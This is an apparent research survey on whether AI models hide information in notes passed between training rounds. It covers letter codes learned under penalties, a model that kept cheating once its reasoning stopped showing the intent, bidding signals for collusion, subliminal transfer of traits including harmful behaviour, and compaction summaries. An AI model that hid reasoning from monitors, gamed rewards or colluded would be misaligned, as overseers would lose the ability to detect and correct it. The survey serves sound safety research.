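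A second task asked the model to track a coin through a series of flips. Training penalised "heads" and "tails" and later their initials. In one successful run, the model used R for heads and L for tails. To test whether it relied on these letters, Skaf and colleagues began its reasoning with the same letter on all 320 problems, whether or not that letter was correct. Accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 56 per cent with R and 55 per cent with L, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Supplying only the words that introduce the first flip had no effect, so the letters themselves influenced the answer.

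*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* (2025) describes in more detail how difficult this was to produce. The model found a way to solve the task while avoiding the penalty in only one of the three final runs, although the researchers had adjusted the training to encourage experimentation. In some runs it kept using "H" and "T", even though changing a single letter would have raised the reward. In several runs it used "S" and "D" instead, which a commenter suggested meant "same" and "different". If so, another language model might have understood them without a key.

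The model had more trouble finding a code than using one. It learned quickly when the researchers suggested code words. It also learned faster when they added ready-made solutions to its training data, and faster still as they increased the share to 10 per cent. In iterated training, an earlier model's notes might supply such examples. If developers train later models on those notes, one lucky discovery could mean that the later models don't have to find a code themselves.

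A third experiment tested whether a code would spread beyond the words that training penalised. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what characters in a story believed, and lost reward for using certain characters' names in its reasoning. It soon also avoided names it had never seen in training, replacing them with nicknames, initials or unrelated words. Its scores stayed roughly the same after an initial dip.

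This suggests that a model can learn a general way of avoiding a category of words. But the coin task was the only one in which Skaf and colleagues tested whether the substitutes affected the answers. In some of the story examples, the model mistook a subject for a person's name, so some substitutes may not have been working codes. In early runs the model also wrote names in lower case, apparently because its instructions had asked for lower-case answers. Small details of a prompt can evidently influence which code a model finds.

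### Penalties on thoughts, and on outputs alone

In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on its tasks. Training penalised the model when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The monitor looked for the intention rather than for particular words. According to Skaf and colleagues, the incriminating thoughts disappeared but the cheating continued.

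This is good evidence that a penalty can remove a warning sign without removing the behaviour. The model may no longer have needed to write those thoughts down, so this isn't evidence of a code. Schulz and colleagues point out that nobody showed the model still relied on the altered reasoning. Whether a thought is encoded or left out matters for notes because the next round doesn't have the writer's internal state. If the thought is left out completely, only its visible consequences can reach the next round.

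OpenAI's researchers proposed leaving written reasoning out of training and penalising only the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that reasoning can still become less open. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces that reasoning.

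*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* introduces two remedies and reports that they made reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings, with similar or better task performance. An earlier test by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, was more limited. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that it used a single task, with a form of cheating that probably needed little or no reasoning. If the obfuscation effect carries over to iterated training, penalising what models write in their notes could also make their private reasoning less useful to an auditor.

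### Attempts that failed

The first negative results came from two quick experiments that Roger published in 2023. In the first, GPT-2 Large, an early language model, was given a film review with a randomly chosen label, "red" or "blue", and had to continue the review. A second model read the continuation and guessed the colour, and its accuracy determined GPT-2's reward. After 200 training steps of 128 reviews each, the second model still guessed no better than chance.

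GPT-2 could learn easier tasks from this kind of training. When Roger rewarded positive reviews instead, it quickly learned to write more positive ones. When its initial training data sometimes included words related to the correct colour, it began to use them more often, and the reader learned to rely on them. Training could strengthen an existing signal but did not create one.

In this first experiment, GPT-2 could name the colour openly without penalty, but it didn't learn to do that either. The failure seems to reflect the difficulty of establishing any communication more than the difficulty of hiding it.

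Ryan Greenblatt ran the second experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a method close to the selection loop in Ray's argument:

1. The model answers a request after reading that the user is over or under 40.
2. A second copy learns to guess the user's age group from the answer.
3. GPT-4 Turbo rejects answers that contain an obvious hint.
4. The first model trains on the remaining answers for which the guess was right.

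Greenblatt repeated this until performance levelled off after six passes, but the guesses were never significantly better than chance. Without the filter for obvious hints, the model learned to hint openly, and accuracy rose above 70 per cent. In this experiment, the penalty suppressed the information rather than teaching the model to hide it.

Each training stage used 500 examples. At that size, chance typically moves an even split by about 2.2 percentage points, so a 2-point lean, like the one in the earlier calculation based on Ray's argument, would be hard to tell from noise. Reducing the typical error to 1 point would take about 2,500 examples. The task would be harder still because the reader would also have to find the right pattern among many possible ones.

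One commenter objected that Roger had no comparison in which the same training did produce a hidden code. Without one, it's hard to tell whether hiding is difficult or the training was too weak. Greenblatt agreed that the method was quite weak and suspected this was the main reason for the result. Roger had also warned that the experiments took only a couple of days, and he expected better training to succeed.

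Farquhar and colleagues also got an inconclusive result when they trained two models to bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each model had its own price limit, and the two could have earned more by secretly agreeing who would win each auction at a very low price. During training, the models tried several ways of sharing their limits, including signals in the size of their bids. These attempts raised their rewards for a time, but the models always went back to ordinary bidding. Farquhar and colleagues blame the long episodes and the difficulty of training two models at once.

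### More recent failures, and an exception

Schulz and colleagues provide stronger evidence about hidden reasoning. They told models what to do, so a model's failure can't be explained by it never thinking to hide anything. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to hide values it was given in about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. When it had to work out the values while hiding them, it still recorded only 69 per cent correctly after 760 steps, when guessing would get 50 per cent. Letting it design its own code didn't help.

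Schulz and colleagues think the difficulty arises because, at each point in the text, the model must simultaneously decode its last hidden value, calculate the next one, hide it and continue the visible answer. They also repeated an experiment by Zolkowski and colleagues (2025) that had reported a small benefit from hidden reasoning, and concluded that the benefit probably had another cause.

The exception was a puzzle in which the model tries several ways of packing items. Which packings it tries is largely arbitrary, so the choice can carry information without interfering with the visible task. When training rewarded each hidden value, the 35-billion-parameter model learned hidden reasoning on this puzzle in about 20 steps.

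When training rewarded only the final answer, the smaller model's accuracy stayed at chance. A model with 397 billion parameters reached 100 per cent accuracy within 30 steps and began recording the hidden values correctly, although nothing rewarded it for doing so. The instructions had described the code, so the model didn't have to invent one. Still, the result shows that rewarding only the final answer can be enough to make a large model use an available code. It also makes failures in GPT-2 and other small models less reassuring about what larger models will do.

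### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how much the reader could gain from the secret, what happened to open statements, and whether the hidden content was already connected to the visible text.

| Experiment | Hidden content | Response to open statements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Details of a photograph | The map had to look real | The networks hid the details in the map |
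| Farquhar and colleagues | Nationality, which predicted the correct decision | Penalty from a language model | Tone conveyed nationality |
| Skaf and colleagues, coin task | Which side was up | Penalty for listed strings | One of three runs found substitutes |
| Roger, reviews | A random colour | None | No communication |
| Greenblatt's test | Whether a user was over 40 | GPT-4 Turbo rejected obvious hints | No hidden communication |

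A strong reward for passing on the secret was not enough to produce hiding. In Roger's test, knowing the colour would have raised the reader's accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent, a larger gain than knowing nationality offered in the loan task. In both cases, the secret was no more than 1 bit.

The connection to the visible text seems more important. In the loan task, nationality always matched the correct decision, so the writer only had to make an application sound good or bad, and Gemini could already respond to that. In the GPT-2 experiment, the colour was random, so the writer had to invent a signal while the reader learned to recognise it. This comparison is suggestive at best, since the experiments also used very different models and training methods.

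Penalties had different effects for a similar reason. In the multiplication task, the model already needed the forbidden symbol and had many familiar substitutes. In Greenblatt's test, the answers didn't have to mention age, so once the obvious hints were removed, the model had little from which to develop hidden ones. A penalty is therefore most likely to produce hidden content when the task depends on the forbidden information and the model has another easy way to express it.

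Slanted emphasis in the notes is therefore a more immediate concern than an elaborate cipher. A model that has learned which plan leads to a high score can present the evidence for that plan more favourably, which can persuade the next model without a shared code.

### Experiments with many rounds

None of these text experiments passed a note beyond a second round. Greenblatt's test had six cycles of training, but each answer went from one writer to one reader. The auctions had many turns, but the models exchanged bids rather than continuing each other's work. No published experiment appears to have rewarded the outcome of a chain of more than two rounds and then checked the notes for hidden content.

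The longest sequences in Farquhar and colleagues' paper come from a simple grid game with up to 50 moves and no notes. The player is supposed to push one box into a hole, and the game ends when a camera sees the box go in. A player that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and score twice. The player didn't learn this trick when trained with MONA, but the trick became more common as training took more future moves into account. When blocking the camera required more boxes, the trick appeared only once training took even more future moves into account.

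One possible compromise for iterated training is to reward a note for its effects over the next few rounds but not for the final result. The grid game suggests that a short limit could prevent some long schemes. However, the loan experiment needed only one handover, so rewarding a note for its effects on just the next round could be enough to produce a slanted note.

A slant in a note could last for many rounds without any later model recognising it or trying to pass it on. If the first summary leaves out a favourable fact, for example, later models can't restore it unless they have another source.

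To test this, researchers could extend the loan task by having each summary rewritten several times before the decision. They could train some models on the final result and others with step approval, and change the applicant's nationality to see how much of its influence survives each round. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* suggests a related comparison between learning to hide reasoning and learning to hide messages that one copy of a model leaves for another when a long task exceeds the model's text limit.

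## Hidden traits passed on when notes become training data

A note can also influence later rounds as training data, when developers train the next model to imitate the last one's writing. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that this kind of training can pass on a model's traits, such as a favourite animal, through text unrelated to those traits. *Nature* published a version in 2026 under the title *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

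### Owls in lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of the basic experiment, which uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student.

1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love a particular animal.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of random numbers.
3. Software throws out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
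4. Researchers train the student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) write in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* that students of a teacher that favoured owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter removed 23 to 38 per cent of the number lists and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Computer code and written-out maths solutions also carried traits.

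Cloud and colleagues then used teachers that earlier training had made broadly harmful. They filtered out numbers with negative associations as well, but some students still began to give harmful answers. This result matters most for iterated training because the students picked up more than a harmless preference. A news report on the study, Hughes's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, takes its title from one of the harmful answers.

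The controls help narrow down the cause. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) point out in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that shuffling the numbers across all the answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so having the same set of numbers was not enough. Transfer also mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models (the models developers start with before further training).

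The Turkish news site DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu* reports another control, in which merely showing a model the teacher's outputs did not have the same effect as training on them. A note that has no effect on a model that reads it may therefore still change a model that trains on it.

### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with identical parameters. The teacher takes a small training step towards some trait, and the student then takes a step towards imitating the teacher's output on any data. If the student's step is small enough, it cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training goal.

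Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the central step in symbols. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training data respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's outputs have then shifted by about JΔ. A student that takes one step to reduce this difference changes its own parameters in proportion to

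JᵀJΔ.

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length is never negative, so the student moves partly towards the teacher, or not at all if the trait has no effect on these outputs.

A toy model with two parameters, p and q, shows how a trait can pass from a teacher to a student through unrelated data. The model's output on number lists is p + q, and its liking for owls is q. The teacher and the student both start with p and q at 0. Training on owls raises the teacher's q to 1, so its output on number lists also rises to 1. The student is then trained only to match that output. Because p and q affect the output equally, training raises both until each is 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for owls, though it was trained only on number lists.

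Now suppose the student comes from another family of models, in which the output on number lists is p − q. Training it to copy the same rise of 1 moves p to 0.5 and q to −0.5, which lowers its preference for owls. When models differ internally, training on the same numbers can strengthen or weaken the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that, in real networks, a bias passes from one model to another only if both have the same internal structures linking it to a shift in the numbers.

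Small networks show the effect clearly. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits but also has a few extra, untrained outputs. A student network learns only to copy those extra outputs on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. On average, the students recognised 55 per cent of digits, against about 10 per cent by chance, although their training had included no digits or labels.

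The theorem covers only one small step, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora found that about 78 per cent of the student's steps pointed slightly towards the trait, with an average overlap of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When they removed the part of each step that pointed towards the trait, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, and the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. This remedy requires knowing the trait in advance. A more general remedy penalised the student for moving away from the original model, with the penalty fading during training, but it left accuracy at 49 per cent.

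A student that shares a starting point with its teacher doesn't necessarily pick up much of the teacher's traits. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had students copy only the teachers' answers about digits. A narrow network passed on about 41 per cent of the error, wider ones passed on less, and networks designed for images passed on almost nothing. Transfer also weakened once a teacher had moved too far from the shared start. How much of a trait passes on therefore depends on how much the trait affects the outputs the student copies.

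### Why this is not a coded message

In language models, the trait seems to pass from teacher to student as a direction in the model's internal activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activity in a fairly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internals learns a similar shift as it learns to predict those numbers, which makes it favour cats too. Removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote removed nearly all of the effect. Students also learned random directions that had no meaning.

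The student can pick up the trait by learning to produce the numbers, without working out what they might stand for. The teacher doesn't need to intend to pass it on, because the shift affects whatever it writes. Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap measures how much more a text helps one reader than another, so it could be zero for a list of numbers that changes any model trained on it.

Training data may instil a hidden trait even without a teacher model. In the preliminary study *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on random numbers that no model had written. They estimated how much each number would push the model towards a chosen animal, then left out some numbers on that basis. This changed the models' stated favourite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs that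 followed the same recipe.

Limiting how much hidden information a single note can carry gives little protection against this route, because the signal can be spread over the whole dataset. For example, picking one animal out of 16 takes 4 bits. Spread over 10,000 number lists, that is 0.0004 bits per list, far below the roughly 5 bits that may survive paraphrasing in a 300-word note.

Changing the reward may not help much either. Step approval removes the incentive to hide something useful, but subliminal learning can happen without an incentive. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass through the scores a model gives a student's work, even though the student never sees anything the judge writes. The transfer was inconsistent, occurring for some pairs of traits but not others. If it also occurs with notes, an overseer model could pass on its own traits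 just by approving some notes over others.

### When transfer occurs, and what passes on

Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile product of one training method, LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. In their tests, transfer rose and then fell as the add-on grew, and it vanished when they trained the whole model. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Full training may therefore weaken the effect in some models, but it doesn't reliably prevent it.

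Transfer also depends on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers with that prompt and 13 per cent without it, close to the original model's 9 per cent. In iterated training, every round would probably use similar instructions, so a trait could appear during the work but not in a test with a different prompt.

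Researchers disagree about which part of the data carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that transfer depends mostly on the few places where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Tang and colleagues found that the overall frequency of each number can matter more. When they replaced a teacher's lists with random draws that matched only those frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. A filter designed for one model might therefore miss most of the signal in another.

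Models can pass on skills too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on text from a copy that was good at it. In one setup its accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8 per cent, while text from an ordinary copy gave no improvement.

The student may also end up with a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often moved towards colours similar to the teacher's favourite, sometimes more than towards the favourite itself. An auditor who checks only for the teacher's trait could miss the student's.

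These experiments are less clear evidence that a teacher passes on objectives. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that when a teacher loves owls, a student that names owls may have acquired the preference or may only be more likely to think of owls. The students that give harmful answers are better evidence, but giving harmful answers is different from pursuing a goal over many rounds.

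### Faithful paraphrases in ordinary prose

Notes are usually prose, so the experiment by Gisler and colleagues is more relevant than those that used numbers. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and software removed any that contained words associated with the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

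These students chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral paraphraser did, and eagles 11 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were 2 to 3 points, and the result for owls could have been due to chance.

Gisler and colleagues also had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as a sentence calling them vicious bullies. A person reading the paraphrases would find only complaints about dolphins, but students trained on them still chose dolphins 18 points more often. A neutral model's paraphrases of the same insults had no clear effect, so the mere mention of dolphins does not explain the result.

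*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites an earlier study for the claim that paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. According to Gisler and colleagues, that study instead reworded the student's prompts. They also show that a paraphraser can add a trait of its own. So if developers train on paraphrased notes, it matters which model paraphrased them and whether that model shares a base with the student.

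### Do traits cross between model families?

Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common, mostly in small models. The table shows how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
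| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows more transfer than chance would produce, so a shared starting point is not necessary, though it makes transfer far stronger. The largest gains across models often came after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability.

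Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen model that favoured cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student did so in a few per cent. In *Beyond Owls*, a Nemotron student learned nothing about counting letters from the Qwen teacher's text, although it learned the skill easily when trained on it directly.

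Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through prose than through numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between families through natural language. Gisler and colleagues note that Draganov's texts still had some association with the trait after filtering, so part of that transfer may have come from visible content. Nobody has repeated the stricter paraphrase test across families.

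Using a teacher from a different model family may help least when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues found that, with this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, a teacher made from the other model had more effect than one made from the student's own base model. A scheme that trains only on written notes doesn't use these probabilities, which carry more information than the text alone.

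### Ten rounds in a row

Vo and colleagues ran the closest test of iterated training. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour owls and had each write 30,000 lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that passed a filter for digits and punctuation, and that copy wrote the next set of lists. They repeated this for ten rounds. Only the first three copies were trained on text about owls.

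The teachers named an owl every time they were asked to choose an animal. Their first students did so in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth-round students in 21.1 per cent. The original model never named an owl in 300 answers. The decline slowed over time. Each student kept about 86 per cent of its predecessor's rate in the earlier rounds and about 93 per cent in the later ones. Ten rounds are too few to tell whether the trait would disappear.

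These figures are probably higher than a typical chain would give, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for how many of their lists passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of lists that passed ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. A fourth chain, whose teacher answered mostly in words, passed on nothing.

When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-round students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity had still shifted in the teachers' direction. Adding a student's shift to the original model at high strength made it name owls in about 19 per cent of answers, even without the prompt. A trait can therefore seem to have disappeared when it is only inactive in the test context.

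*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) compared restarting from the original model each round with continuing from the previous round's weights. The traits studied, such as flattery and superstition, were visible in the text. With restarts, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same, and one lasted at least 20 rounds. When each round's model continued from the previous weights and learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, the traits often grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme. Restarting mostly stopped this growth. Whether hidden traits would also grow under continued training is untested.

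### What this would mean for notes between rounds

No study has trained a chain of models on realistic notes, so applying these results to such a chain requires inference. For example, the second model in an iterated scheme might acquire an unintended preference for one supplier during reward training, and its notes would then join the third model's training data.

If the third model continues from the second model's weights, it already has the preference, and training on the notes may maintain or strengthen it. If it restarts from the base model, it doesn't inherit the preference through its weights, but it still shares a starting point with the model that wrote the notes, so the conditions for subliminal learning remain. This applies to any two rounds if every round restarts from the same base. Judging by the two multi-round experiments, a restart is more likely to prevent the trait from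 growing than to erase it.

Starting the third model from a different family should weaken the transfer considerably, though less reliably for prose than for numbers. The protection also depends on which models wrote all the notes in the dataset. If the fourth model is from the first family and trains on stored notes written by the second model, the writer and the student again share a base. Developers would need to record which model wrote each note and exclude notes from the student's own family.

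Real training data would probably be more mixed than the data in these experiments, where each student trained only on its predecessor's output. Notes from people and other models might dilute a trait until it no longer passes on, but Vo and colleagues say this is an open question. Real notes can also recommend the supplier openly, and a model trained on them could pick up the preference from their plain meaning.

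If people wrote the notes unaided, there would be no shared starting point, because no model's internal activity would have shaped the wording. The next model could still learn the writers' own habits and biases, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to drift towards an earlier model's traits. In amplification, though, people work with a model's help. Gisler and colleagues' result suggests that even asking a model to tidy up a note without changing its meaning could pass on that model's traits.

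A model might also pass on traits by choosing which human-written notes to use for training. Long and Paulo changed a model's preferences purely by leaving out some of its training data. However, they calculated the effect of each number separately, which is far more precise than accepting or rejecting whole notes, so ordinary quality checks may not have this effect. Having people or a model from another family choose the notes would be an easy precaution.

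## What has been observed in models that write summaries for themselves

Models already write notes for themselves in everyday use. A long programming or research task produces more text than a model can read at once, so the model summarises its work and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Compaction resembles an iterated scheme in which the same model writes and reads the notes, and its weights do not change during the task.

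Models that can read more text will still need notes. According to *MEMENTO* (2026), models underuse information in long inputs and can perform worse as the input grows, so a larger input limit only postpones the problem. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work through compaction. The model had worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours.

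### Rewarding every note for the final answer

The simplest systems ask a model for a summary without training it to write one. Several newer systems train the model to write summaries, based on the result of the whole task. *ReSum* (2025) rewards a search model for a correct final answer, however often it summarised its work along the way. This kind of reward, called outcome reward, is the most likely to favour hidden content.

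Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, also train a model's summaries together with the rest of its work. On complex searches, their model improved further when they allowed it more rounds of summarising than it had in training. Habits that a model learns over a few rounds can therefore continue for more rounds than it was rewarded for in training.

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen et al., 2025) describes such training in detail. The system answers a question about a document too long to read at once.

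1. The model reads the question, its current memory and the next 5,000 tokens of the document.
2. It writes a new memory of up to 1,024 tokens, which replaces the old one.
3. It repeats these steps until the document ends.
4. It answers using only the question and the last memory.

Here the memory is the note, and each pass is a round. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model tries each question 16 times, and the training signal for an attempt is its reward minus the average reward across all 16. If 12 attempts are right, each of them gets +0.25 and each wrong attempt gets −0.75. Training applies that signal to every word of every memory in the attempt, so a turn of phrase in the third memory gets as much credit as the sentence that contained the answer.

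As in Ray's loop, training penalizes the model for moving away from the original model, but the penalty is very light. At the weight that Yu and colleagues used, one bit of divergence lowers the reward about as much as losing 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. A code that used one bit in each of 12 memories would therefore increase the total reward if it raised accuracy by 1 percentage point.

The training documents took roughly 6 to 12 rounds to read. The larger of two trained models, with 14 billion parameters, answered 80 per cent of questions correctly on the shortest test documents and 71 per cent on documents of 3.5 million tokens, which take about 700 rounds. Yu and colleagues also put some of the essential facts at the very start of a document and the rest at the very end. Even over about 90 rounds, the model did no worse than when the facts were scattered at random.

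Outcome reward can evidently teach a model to carry a visible fact through dozens of rewrites. A hidden message would be harder to carry, because the model would also have to decode it and encode it again in each round. The tests measured the quality of answers and summaries, so they do not show whether any memory contained hidden content.

### What the memories look like

The memories that Yu and colleagues published are in plain English. In one example, the model is asked where the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first passage mentions Ghost, a Swedish songwriting team based in New York City, but not the film, and the model records the team as possibly relevant. Two rounds later it finds the director, Adriana Trigiani, who is based in Greenwich Village, and adds her to the memory. It eventually answers correctly, with the Swedish songwriters still in the memory at the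 end.

Such leftovers can do harm. Another question was about the headquarters of a company where the singer Sachin Warrier had worked. By round 60, the memory had filled up with the head offices of unrelated companies, including a Canadian pizza chain. In round 289 the model found the right company, but it added the fact at the end of a full memory, where the length limit cut it off, and the final answer was wrong.

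Both examples show that a model trained on results can write notes containing a good deal of text with no visible purpose, though neither suggests a code. An auditor would struggle to tell whether the model kept the pizza chain by accident or because the next round responds to it. A faithful paraphraser would keep the pizza chain too.

When Yu and colleagues enlarged the memory to 4,096 tokens and shortened the passages to make room, the 14-billion-parameter model's average score on one set of documents fell slightly, from 51 to 48.5 per cent. A fairly tight length limit seems to do little harm on this kind of task.

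### A programmer's handover notes

The company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, in a similar way. Cassano and Rush describe the loop in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, a post Cursor published in March 2026. Composer works until its text reaches a set length, such as 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. The software then prompts it for a summary and gives it some space to think before writing. The next round starts from that summary and a record of the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. When the task ends, the final reward applies to everything Composer wrote, including all the summaries.

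Composer's trained summaries average about 1,000 tokens. Untrained summaries produced with carefully written instructions ran to more than 5,000 tokens and caused about twice as many errors. Composer's own instructions are little more than "Please summarize the conversation", so the form of its summaries comes largely from training.

Cassano and Rush call the summaries human-readable and print one in full. It comes from a task in which Composer had to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor, which took 170 turns. The summary condenses more than 100,000 tokens into sections on the goal, the work so far, the errors fixed and the remaining problems. It is addressed to "the next assistant" and is dense with file names and abbreviations, but a programmer could follow it.

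Composer also reported in the summary that it had rewritten how the user's program for running the finished game handles memory. An overseer would want to know this whether or not the change was acceptable, and Composer disclosed it openly and marked it as important. Outcome reward encouraged Composer to include it, because the next round had to work with the altered program.

One example can't show that Composer's other summaries are equally open, and Cassano and Rush describe no test for hidden content. At the half a bit per token assumed earlier, a summary of this length could hide about 500 bits. There is also little pressure on Composer to hide anything, since Cassano and Rush mention no penalty for stating useful facts.

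### Rewards that stop short of the final result

*SUMONE* (2026) trains a small summarising model by scoring each summary on how well the original record can be rebuilt from it. It reports that this score gives a clearer training signal than a judge's rating of the whole summary.

The judge's rating may be the safer choice for avoiding hidden content, because it is closer to step approval. A reward for reconstruction favours anything that helps reconstruct the original, whether or not a person can see it. CycleGAN's networks were trained with this kind of reward when they hid photographs in maps.

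*Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trains an external manager to decide what to keep in a working model's context. The working model stays fixed, so the two cannot develop a code together. But the manager could still learn to exploit how the working model already reads text, as Gemini did in the version of the loan experiment that graded summaries with a fixed copy.

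In *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, a model splits off a subtask, finishes it and keeps only a short summary of the outcome. Training rewards individual steps as well as the whole task. The step rewards encourage sensible splitting, but because training runs end to end, the model still has an incentive to write summaries that help it succeed later.

### Handovers that people can't read, or don't

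A handover can also be text copied from the model's reasoning instead of a summary. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) introduces Delethink, a training method that cuts a model's reasoning into chunks of about 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the software keeps the question, the first hundred or so tokens and the last half of the chunk word for word, deletes the rest, and lets the model continue. Rewards depend on the whole chain of chunks, which could include about 23 in the longest training runs.

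Aghajohari and colleagues report that the model learns to write down, near the end of each chunk, what it will need next. The carried text therefore serves as both reasoning and note. At about 4,000 tokens, it is roughly four times as long as a Composer summary. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* confirms that models control their reasoning less well than their finished text, which partly mitigates the risk of hidden messages.

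Even without this training, models with up to 120 billion parameters could often continue from such fragments. So reasoning models may already tend to restate important information as they work, which would make it easier for training to shape what they carry forward.

Other handovers are designed so that users can't read them. OpenAI's developer documentation describes an encrypted compaction item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next run, and calls the item opaque and not meant for people to interpret. This design doesn't show that the item contains anything improper, and OpenAI may be able to inspect it. But a developer who built an iterated training scheme on it could not read the notes or have a paraphraser rewrite them.

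Cassano and Rush mention research that stores the earlier context as lists of numbers instead of text. They say these methods are currently much slower. If that changes, developers will have to choose between efficient handovers and readable ones, and hidden messages in ordinary prose will matter less.

### Does the wording of Claude's reasoning matter?

None of these systems came with a test for hidden content, so the best evidence about a widely used model comes from its written reasoning. In 2025, researchers tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet stored extra information in the wording of its reasoning, for example by using a numbered list to mean one thing and a bulleted list to mean another.

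Researchers collected 10,000 pieces of reasoning that had led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct answers in mathematics, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the original wording helped the model in ways its plain meaning did not, the second copy should have solved fewer problems than the first.

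The two copies scored almost the same on 1,500 attempts at a standard set of mathematics problems. The researchers roughly estimated how much hidden reasoning the test could have missed. If paraphrasing broke only a fifth of the link between wording and answers, hidden reasoning could account for about five times the measured gap, or 7 percentage points of accuracy. Written reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

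Further tests mostly supported this finding. Smaller models gained much less from the reasoning, but they gained about as much from the paraphrases as from the originals. A model that counted from 1 to 3,000 before answering did poorly, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from producing more text. Deleting a fifth of the words lowered performance considerably, but it did so for paraphrased reasoning too, which makes that result hard to interpret.

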